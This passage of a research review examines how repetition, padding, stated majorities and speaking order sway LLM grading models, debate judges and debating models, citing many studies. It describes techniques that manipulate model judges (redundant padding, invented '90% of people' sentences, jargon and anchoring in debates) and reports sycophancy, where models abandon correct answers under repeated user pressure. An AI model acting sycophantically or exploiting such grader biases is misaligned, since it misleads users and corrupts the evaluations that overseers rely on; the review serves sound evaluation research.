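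The correct probability depends on the evidence, but the benefit of receiving that evidence also depends on how well the model would have done alone. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% of the time after a wrong one. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The tool helps a model that would have scored 50% alone and harms one that would have scored 85%. Kawada and Kellis give the reliability a tool needs before it helps:

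required reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong suggestion) / (accuracy after a correct suggestion − accuracy after a wrong suggestion)

This is 43% for the weaker model in the example and 93% for the stronger one. Real models also differ in how well they resist wrong suggestions, which the example holds constant. Across twelve open-weight models and eight kinds of problem, Kawada and Kellis found that identical evidence changed from helpful to harmful as the models' own ability rose. The models also adopted a wrong suggestion more readily when it matched a mistake they already tended to make. A source that shares a model's typical mistakes therefore does more damage than one that is wrong just as often but at random.

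## Models that grade answers

A grader rarely gives a probability that experimenters can check against a correct one. They instead test the grader by making two versions of the same answer, one of which repeats itself or contains padding. If the extra text adds nothing useful, the grader is wrong to prefer the longer version.

### The repetitive list

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind. They took 23 model-written answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. For example, if the original tips for a traveller were to book early, pack light and carry water, the new answer would start with tips to reserve in advance, take little luggage and bring something to drink, followed by the original three.

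The longer version takes more time to read and adds no information. A reader may even look for a difference between two items that mean the same thing. The researchers therefore counted a failure each time a judge preferred the longer version. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they could recognise equal quality when the wording matched. Because the sample is small, GPT-4's true failure rate could plausibly be between 1% and 28%, but chance cannot explain the gap between its rate and those of the other two judges.

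The cause of the failures is less clear, because the reworded list both doubled the number of items and lengthened the answer. Either change could have made the answer look more thorough.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) later found that verbatim repetition had the opposite effect. They pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times in a row and had a GPT-4 judge compare the results with ordinary answers. The tripled answers won less than half the time, and long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But GPT-4 had also resisted the reworded lists, so the result does not show how Claude-v1 or GPT-3.5 would have treated exact copies. Unlike a reworded list, an answer pasted three times may also look like a malfunction.

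### Redundant padding and reasoning

Later tests replaced the lists with general padding. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) lengthened answers to 500 mathematics and science questions and checked whether six judges kept their verdicts. They also had each judge repeat its verdict on the unchanged answers, a check that most padding tests omit. GPT-4o gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time without padding and 97.7% with it. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was the least stable, with its rate falling from 99.4% to 88.4%. A verdict counted as changed whether it moved toward the longer answer or away from it. When the amount of padding was varied, some judges became biased toward the longer answers and others against them.

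In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge resists padding better if it reasons before giving a verdict. They used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Another model padded the worse answer with relevant but redundant sentences, under instructions to add no new information. The judge was Qwen3-4B, a small model whose reasoning can be switched on or off.

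The judge's consistency score rose from 73.9 to 83.5 with reasoning. It rose from 59.5 to 71.9 on difficult chat questions and from 88.3 to 95.1 on reasoning tasks. Padding was the hardest of the six tested biases for the judge, with or without reasoning.

Reasoning clearly helped, but perhaps by making the judge more accurate overall rather than by teaching it to discount redundancy. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from 60% to 79% on the difficult chat questions and from 77% to 96% on the reasoning tasks. A judge that can work out which answer is right has less need to rely on how thorough an answer looks. The main results also don't include a run with no padding, so it's unclear how many of the changed verdicts were due to randomness in the judge's output.

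### Judges that like padding and judges that don't

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that newer judges do not share a single preference. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer − share in which it prefers the shorter one

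If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of the 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 8, and declares a tie in 12, its score is 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44. A judge that always declares a tie scores zero.

The table also shows results for two more elaborate prompts. One required step-by-step analysis. The other combined this with a list of scoring criteria and showed each pair in both orders. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

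| Judge | Bias, basic prompt | Bias, step by step | Bias, combined prompt | Prefers complete answer to cut one, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers. Claude and GPT-4o had little preference for either length. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, and GPT-4o chose it two more times.

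The scores measure a preference for length more directly than a preference for filler. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so in those 16 a judge who preferred the longer answer was choosing the one without the added elaboration.

Asking Claude and GPT-4o for step-by-step analysis shifted their preferences towards longer answers, whereas reasoning had made Qwen3-4B more resistant to padding. The tasks may explain the difference. Qwen3-4B had to pick the better of two answers, so more reasoning could help it find the right one. In Soumik's pairs, neither answer was supposed to be better, so a judge that looks hard for a difference may choose the answer with more detail. Qwen3-4B also used a built-in reasoning mode, while Claude and GPT-4o were prompted to reason.

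A preference for longer answers is sometimes correct. For example, advice on treating a burn is worse if it stops before explaining when to see a doctor. Soumik paired 25 full answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer (see the last column of the table). This test would expose a judge that does well on padded answers only because it marks down every long answer.

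Some models that score answers for training prefer short answers too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of these reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. One model, based on the older DeBERTa design, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy but only 50% when it was concise, no better than guessing. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, with the largest gap being 81% against 56%. The wordy versions contained extra explanation and context, so this result concerns length and detail rather than repetition.

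### What the tests vary

When a model judges answers about pictures, repetition can appear in the question as well as in the answer. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) added to the question a detailed caption of the picture, which the judge could already see. The answer stayed the same, so its score out of 10 should have too. They measured stability on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.936 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.735. For an answer that first received 8 points, these figures correspond to average changes of about 0.4 and 1.9 points. Four Claude and Gemini models were tested with and without reasoning, and all four were slightly more stable with it. Some of the changes could be corrections, because an accurate caption may help a judge that has misread the picture.

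The tests differ in how closely they isolate repetition.

| Test | What the researchers add | Other possible reasons for a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive list | The same advice in new words | More items and greater length |
| Answer pasted three times | Verbatim copies | Greater length and an odd appearance |
| Redundant padding | Relevant sentences with no new information | Greater length, and sentences that restate no particular claim |
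| Expanded answer | Elaboration without new facts | Greater length and possibly clearer explanation |
| Redundant caption | A description of the picture, placed in the question | Help with reading the picture |

The tests with the list and the pasted answer come closest to isolating the effect of repetition, because the experimenters know exactly what they repeated. But neither compares the repetition with unrelated text of the same length added to the same answer.

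The tests also measure only which answer a judge prefers. A judge might score a repetitive answer higher for seeming thorough, or lower for being tedious, even if the repetition doesn't change how true it would rate the claims. To test for something like the illusory truth effect, researchers would also need the judge to rate how true the repeated claim is.

### Correcting scores for length

Developers can also correct a judge's results afterwards, without changing the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

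The raw win rate was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so with no special instruction its win rate was 50% by definition. Asking it for concise answers lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

The correction starts by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log odds of winning = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ

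The first term is the general difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so going from long to very long matters less than going from short to long. The third term lets the difference between the two models vary by instruction, where γ is the instruction's difficulty.

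After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the chance of winning. Suppose two models are equally good, so the first and third terms are zero, and φ is 1. If one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, its log odds of winning are tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, which is a 68% chance. Without the length term, the chance is 50%. The corrected win rate is the average of these recalculated chances over all instructions.

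After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

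Length control can remove credit for useful content as well as for padding. Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work with language models to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three other instructions. The table shows the win rates of the new answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
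| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge's preferences were closer to people's in every row, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable. Their conclusion is partly unfair, because length control estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long, while the people compared answers of different lengths and may have been biased towards length themselves. But the last row shows a real drawback, since the correction removed the whole advantage of answers that people clearly preferred.

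*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also needs both long and short answers from each model. Otherwise, the regression has little basis for separating a model's quality from the length of its answers. AlpacaEval does not check whether each model's answers vary in this way.

For repetition, the main limitation is that the regression uses only the number of characters or words, not their content. For example, a judge might compare two 150-word answers about whether a bridge closed in March. One cites the council's notice, a bus driver's memory and a dated photograph, while the other cites the notice three times in different words. Because the answers are the same length, the length term is already zero. If the judge picks the repetitive answer 60% of the time, the corrected figure is also 60%, and the advantage is counted as a difference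 in quality.

Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer in the same range of lengths, such as 200 to 400 words. This brought the judge within about one percentage point of people's preferences, but it also doesn't control for repetition, because two answers in the same range can still differ in how often they repeat a claim.

### A stated majority

The bandwagon test measures how a model's verdict changes when the prompt asserts popular agreement instead of repeating a claim. Researchers add a sentence saying that 90% of people believe one of the two answers is better. Both answers stay the same and the prompt grows very little, so verbosity can't explain a changed verdict.

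Ye, Wang and colleagues ran this test on 150 questions from data on user preferences. GPT-4o kept its verdict 79% of the time, Claude 3.5 did so 61% of the time, and the other four judges fell in between. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 judged this kind of question twice with nothing added, they kept their verdicts about 93% and 92% of the time, respectively. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B had a consistency score of 86.6 with the majority sentence, and reasoning raised this to 91.8.

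For most of the six judges, the stated majority changed far more verdicts than padding did, but the two results are not directly comparable. The padding test used factual questions, where one answer was usually clearly better. The majority test used preference questions, where the two answers were closer in quality and a small influence can change the verdict.

Following a majority is not always a mistake, and the judges in these tests had no way to know that the researchers had made the figure up. But a larger majority should normally be stronger evidence, and changing the stated percentage made little difference. The models seem to have reacted to the mention of a majority without weighing its size.

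A judge model might respond to repetition and to a stated majority for different reasons, so a remedy for one might have no effect on the other.

### Instructions to the grader

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common advice to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or to cut answers to a fixed length before judging them. Cutting would work on the repetitive list, because the reworded items come first and the cut would remove the originals. It would fail on an answer that restates each point immediately, because it would keep the early restatements and remove the later points. It would also remove the content that makes a complete answer better.

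*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a grading guide that marks a fault when an answer restates the same conclusion across several sections without adding information, even in new words. The guide allows limited repetition for emphasis, such as a sentence restating the result at the end of a derivation. Unlike a length correction, this rule can catch a repetitive answer of any length. However, the repeated claim may still influence a judge's view of whether the answer is correct, even when the judge marks the fault.

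The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one answer in each pair with fluent but redundant text and tried three prompts on judges from five model families. With the baseline prompt, 4% to 11% of outcomes shifted towards the padded answer. A second prompt cut this to 2% or less, and a third raised it to between 9% and 14%. The share of written explanations that matched the padding's influence was 15% to 26% with the best prompt and 48% to 70% with the worst, so a judge's stated reasons may simply justify a verdict that the padding produced.

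A prompt can improve a judge overall while pushing it toward longer answers. Soumik's combined prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on a standard set of comparisons. On the expanded answers, the same prompt shifted Claude from slightly preferring shorter text to slightly preferring longer text. A developer who checks only overall agreement would miss this shift, so they would also need to test the prompt on padded pairs.

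Ye, Wang and colleagues suggest having a model check the judging prompt for likely biases before judging starts. Claude 3.5 identified the bandwagon sentence in 92% of cases, yet its verdicts changed more than any other judge's when that sentence was present. Developers should therefore remove such a sentence once a model has found it, rather than rely on the judge to ignore it.

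## Judges of debates

A debater can make the same point in every turn. The opponent can object that repeating the point doesn't make it stronger, while a grader comparing two finished answers gets no such objection. It is still unclear whether these objections stop repetition from swaying judges, because experiments on judged debates have mostly varied length, style or speaking order instead.

### The hidden-story experiment

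In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model could read the story, and each argued for one of two answers. The judge, a person or a model, chose between the answers without reading the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote their arguments at the same time in each round. The paper also tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

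| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that judge and one with no help. The main debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, is now obsolete.

Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Model judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue in their own words, because arguing freely helped the side with the wrong answer.

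### Longer arguments and word limits

Early in the project, Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether some debaters argued better or just at greater length. In one of their methods, a second model criticised a draft and the debater then rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer.

To test the effect of length, the researchers told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The resulting six debaters met in a tournament over 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater received an Elo rating, a measure of skill from chess that predicts how often one player beats another:

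expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A 100-point lead in rating means winning about 64% of the time. Ratings rose as the target word count increased. Khan and colleagues concluded that their model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. But a 300-word argument has room for more quotations and fuller replies, so some of the extra wins may have been deserved. The tournament did not include short arguments padded with filler or restatement.

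The researchers then controlled for length. They asked debaters for 100-word arguments, generated three candidates for each argument, and discarded those outside a range of 70 to 150 words. If too few remained, they cut overlong ones to fit. Consultants could write twice as much per turn, so a judge read at most 900 words under either procedure. Model judges also assessed every debate twice, swapping the order of the two answers, because some verdicts depended on which answer came first.

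Under a word limit, a restated point takes space from a new one. The debaters' instructions warned that repeating quotations brought no advantage, but they still repeated them, and weaker debaters did so more often. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence poorly, and Khan and colleagues describe repeated quotations as another common problem. Repetition may therefore have hurt the debater with the correct answer in these debates. But the researchers examined only the debates that judges got wrong, so the analysis doesn't show whether winning debaters repeated themselves just as often.

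Extra rounds give debaters more chances to repeat a point. In debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo remained an accurate judge, but the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on. Their data on this are mixed. When GPT-4-Turbo rated single arguments against a dummy reply, those for the wrong answer became less convincing in later rounds. Extra rounds also add new arguments and more text, so a change in accuracy can't be attributed to repetition.

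### Detective debates with one manipulated side

A word limit does not control how a debater tries to persuade. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side retold facts from the story, then accused its suspect, then answered the other side. The human judges read only the debate.

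Each story had one ordinary debate. To make the manipulated versions, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other side unchanged. They applied four manipulations to each side of each story and wrote two versions of each:

4 stories × (1 ordinary debate + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

The analysis covers 369 people who each judged one debate. The table shows how far each manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it.

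| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stressed one incriminating point and returned to it in the rebuttal | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
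| Verbosity | Wrote more and added another supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined shift is statistically significant. Between 72 and 76 people judged each kind of manipulation, too few to establish any single effect or to show that one was stronger than another.

In the fitted model, people chose the first speaker's side 69.3% of the time when that side was manipulated and 52.0% of the time when the second speaker's side was. The shift of 8.6 points is half of this difference, which assumes that manipulation helps either side about equally. The raw figures fit this assumption poorly. People chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time in ordinary debates, 66.9% when that side was manipulated, and 49.7% when the second speaker's side was, so only the second speaker's side appeared to gain from manipulation. Only 72 people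 judged ordinary debates, so the 70.8% could be off by about ten points. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which side uses these techniques, but weaker evidence that either side gains by using them.

The verbosity result is weak evidence about the effect of repetition. In one example from the instructions, the ordinary argument connects a suspect to a garden through muddy footprints. The verbose one adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that a witness saw the suspect nearby. A judge who finds the verbose argument stronger may be responding to the added evidence. The estimate combines the effects of extra length and an extra reason, and its interval includes zero.

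The anchoring manipulation is closer to repetition, because the debater returned to an earlier point without adding a new reason. It also replaced sentences instead of adding them, so length is less of a concern. But the debater returned to the point only once, and told the judge to weigh the opponent's evidence against it. That instruction could produce an effect even if repeating the point made no difference.

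Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for persuasiveness. Six language models judged every manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Across the 64 debates they kept, about a quarter of the model verdicts had moved, though the selection rule guaranteed at least one in six. In the most extreme case, five of the six models correctly identified a trophy thief in the ordinary debate, but all six chose the innocent suspect when the wrong side used jargon. Because of this selection, the shift of 8.6 points doesn't estimate the effect of a typical wordy or jargon-filled argument. The shift may be closer to what training would produce, because a debater rewarded for convincing a model judge would also keep using the arguments that worked.

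People were about 51% accurate in both the ordinary and the manipulated debates, little better than guessing. Style may influence such judges more than it influenced Khan and colleagues' judges, who saw verified quotations and were right 88% of the time.

### Speaking order and noticing the manipulation

Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than any manipulation. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. People also chose the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%).

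Liu and colleagues interpret these results as an advantage for the first speaker, but they ran each story in only one order. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the result. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. There is still some reason to suspect that order mattered. Readers of the original mysteries identified the trophy thief about as reliably as the culprit in the easiest story, yet only 51% of those judging the trophy debates, where the truthful side spoke second, did so. But a debate can make an easy mystery hard in other ways, so only testing each story in both orders would settle the question.

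Order can also affect model judges, though not always in the same direction. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 and climate depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that a model judge favoured the second speaker. In their format, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before writing and had the last word. Liu and colleagues' second speaker had no extra chance to reply, so the two studies may have measured different advantages. Having both sides write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, removes the extra chance to reply, and swapping the arguments balances the order in which the judge reads them.

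After giving their verdicts, the judges in the detective study said which side had argued with more bias. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more inclined to call it biased.

Those who named the manipulated side were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), which makes sense because half of the manipulated sides were arguing for the truth, so distrusting them led to a mistake. People were also poor at telling whether anyone had used a manipulation. In the manipulated debates 55% reported bias, compared with 49% in the ordinary ones. They recognised verbosity most often, but even then only 15 of 72 named both the side and the technique.

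In the detective study, even the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were 94% accurate. Discarding uncertain verdicts may therefore work well when judges can rely on verified evidence but fail when they must rely mostly on rhetoric.

### How people and models revise their answers

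Judges usually start with some opinion of their own, and a useful debate should correct the mistaken ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking judges for an answer before and after the debate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic, and half with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

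The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This contrast is not clear-cut, because the debate group started ten points lower. The final gap of about nine points could also be due to chance, with roughly a hundred people per condition. However, accuracy also rose by 4 to 11 points in the other three groups that read debates. None of those rises was significant alone, but together they make it more likely that the debates helped.

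The next table compares people with models that received no instructions about what to believe. It shows accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
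| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy rose the most, but all the models except Gemma were still far more accurate than people after the debate. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left them little room to improve. They would lose that advantage on questions whose answers they do not know, and those questions matter most for supervising stronger systems.

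To give the models more room to improve, the researchers told them to adopt either a correct or a false general belief. This lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate significantly raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o's, from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall. Debate moved it slightly further towards whichever belief the prompt had given it, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false.

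The paper's title is too sweeping, since some model judges did correct themselves. An assigned belief is also a poor substitute for a real one. The models had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction.

Khan and colleagues' model judges gained 28 points from debate, far more than any model here. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a model more when it supplies information the model lacks than when it has to overturn a belief the model already holds. Khan and colleagues' judges could not see the story, so they could learn its contents only from the debaters, who could prove them with quotations. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also differed in their models, questions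 and kinds of evidence.

Debates that make human judges more accurate may not do the same for the models that replace them. A developer who used Gemma's verdicts to train another system would have had better labels without the debates. A model therefore needs to be tested as a judge by comparing its accuracy before and after it reads a debate, on questions that have known answers but that it cannot answer from memory. Carro and colleagues' test was limited because its questions required specialised facts but little step-by-step reasoning, no outside experts checked the answers, and some judges were not much weaker than the debater.

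### More judges are not always more opinions

Carro and colleagues also combined verdicts from several judges. When they combined people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

Model panels gained much less. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges did not reliably help under any of the procedures. Seven matching verdicts from copies of one model may provide little more evidence than a single verdict.

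Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models. These judges also had different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the result does not show which kind of variety mattered.

### The missing test of repetition

No published experiment appears to vary only how many times a debater repeats a point and measure the effect on a judge. The closest evidence is the uncertain anchoring result from the detective debates.

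Models restate claims when they debate. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gives an example in which one turn contains the claim that the quality of art can be assessed objectively, and a later turn repeats it with "evaluated" in place of "assessed". In an Arabic example, the two nearly identical claims come from opposing sides. A judge should treat these cases differently because an opponent who accepts a damaging claim, unlike a debater who restates its assigned position, has made a concession, which may be good evidence. An experiment on repetition therefore has to record who repeats a claim as well as how often.

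*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that repetition may be one reason why discussion among several model judges can make their verdicts less reliable. If one judge introduces an argument early and others keep reinforcing it, the group may centre its discussion on that argument instead of reconsidering the criteria. The paper supports this with selected cases but no experiment that varies the number of repetitions.

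Duplicated tables strongly influence models' answers, which gives some reason to expect that repetition also affects model judges. But a debate also gives the judge an opponent's arguments and makes it clear that each side is trying to win, and either could weaken the effect.

Liu and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this. In one version of a debate, the manipulated side would use its extra sentences to restate its main reason in new words. In two other versions of the same debate, it would use them for irrelevant filler or for a new reason, as in the verbosity condition. Comparing the three would separate the effects of repetition, length and evidence. The repeated claim would also need to appear first and last equally often in every version, because a debater who makes a point in every turn also ends on it.

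Such a test would need many more judges. The verbosity estimate, based on 72 people, has a margin of error of almost 12 points. Reducing that margin to four points would take about 600 people for each version.

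## Debaters who hear the same claim again and again

A debater, unlike a judge, already has an answer when it meets an opposing claim. It may give up that answer because someone disagrees, offers a good reason, or keeps disagreeing. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes pressure messages, which express disagreement without adding information (such as "are you sure?"), from evidence messages, which supply something relevant to the question. A claim repeated without new support is a pressure message from the second time onwards. A good debater resists pressure but still responds to evidence, so a model that never changes its answer is also a poor debater.

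### One speaker repeating a claim

*The Earth is Flat because…* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of plain repetition. The researchers chose simple questions that the model could already answer, such as which biblical character was swallowed by a whale. A simulated user first stated a wrong answer (Noah instead of Jonah). For up to three more turns, the user either repeated the claim after the words "I believe" or gave a new false argument for it each time. After every turn, the researchers asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation history. They stopped once the model no longer answered correctly.

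With plain repetition, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had switched to a wrong answer 1.42 to 2.00 times as often after four turns as after one. This measure could not fall, because a model that had switched got no chance to switch back. The experiment also had no condition in which the user asked the question four times without making the claim, so the claim may not have caused some of the later switches.

False arguments misled the models more often than plain repetition did. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, logical arguments misled the model most often in 15, and appeals to the speaker's credentials did in the other five. Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as nearly immune to repetition, even though its rate of wrong answers doubled on one question set. Both can be true, since a very small rate can double and still be small.

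ChatGPT also agreed with the user in about a quarter or more of the conversations while still giving the correct answer in the separate check. So a debater that concedes a point in a transcript may not have changed its answer.

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) placed a false sentence, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey", before a question that the model had previously answered correctly. They varied how many times the sentence was repeated. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly.

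| Copies of the false sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

The second copy of the claim lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points, and the next eight together lowered it by only 7. In Mistral and LLaMA, the first copy lowered accuracy more than the other nine combined. A newer study, *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), also found that a model's answer probabilities approach a limit as repetition increases. When Fastowski and Kasneci asked for the "true" answer, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten copies.

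The models also became more certain of their wrong answers as the copies increased. Fastowski and Kasneci suspect that repetition convinced the models, but there are two simpler explanations. A model that copies a name from its prompt will give that name a high probability if it appears ten times. The set of wrong answers also grew with each added copy, so the averages cover different sets of questions. The experiment had no version with ten unrelated sentences, so the effect of prompt length is also unclear.

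### Repeated pressure on newer models

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer, or endorses an opinion, to agree with a user. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each model answered a question, and a scripted user then pushed the same wrong answer or opinion three times in increasingly direct words. Some users only repeated the claim, while others added a fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity, or an emotional remark.

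The models ended up adopting the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with added fallacies and 13.2% with added emotional remarks. The additions contained no real evidence, so this result does not show how the models would respond to a good new argument.

The model ended up adopting the user's answer in 13.2% of conversations. In 84.0% of these, it changed its answer at the first push, in 9.3% at the second and in 6.6% at the third. So in about 11% of all conversations the model gave in the first time the user made the claim, and in about 2% it gave in only after a repetition. Even that 2% may overstate the effect of repetition, because answers can change whenever someone asks again. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers, compared with 15% to 34% for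 an explicit false counter-claim.

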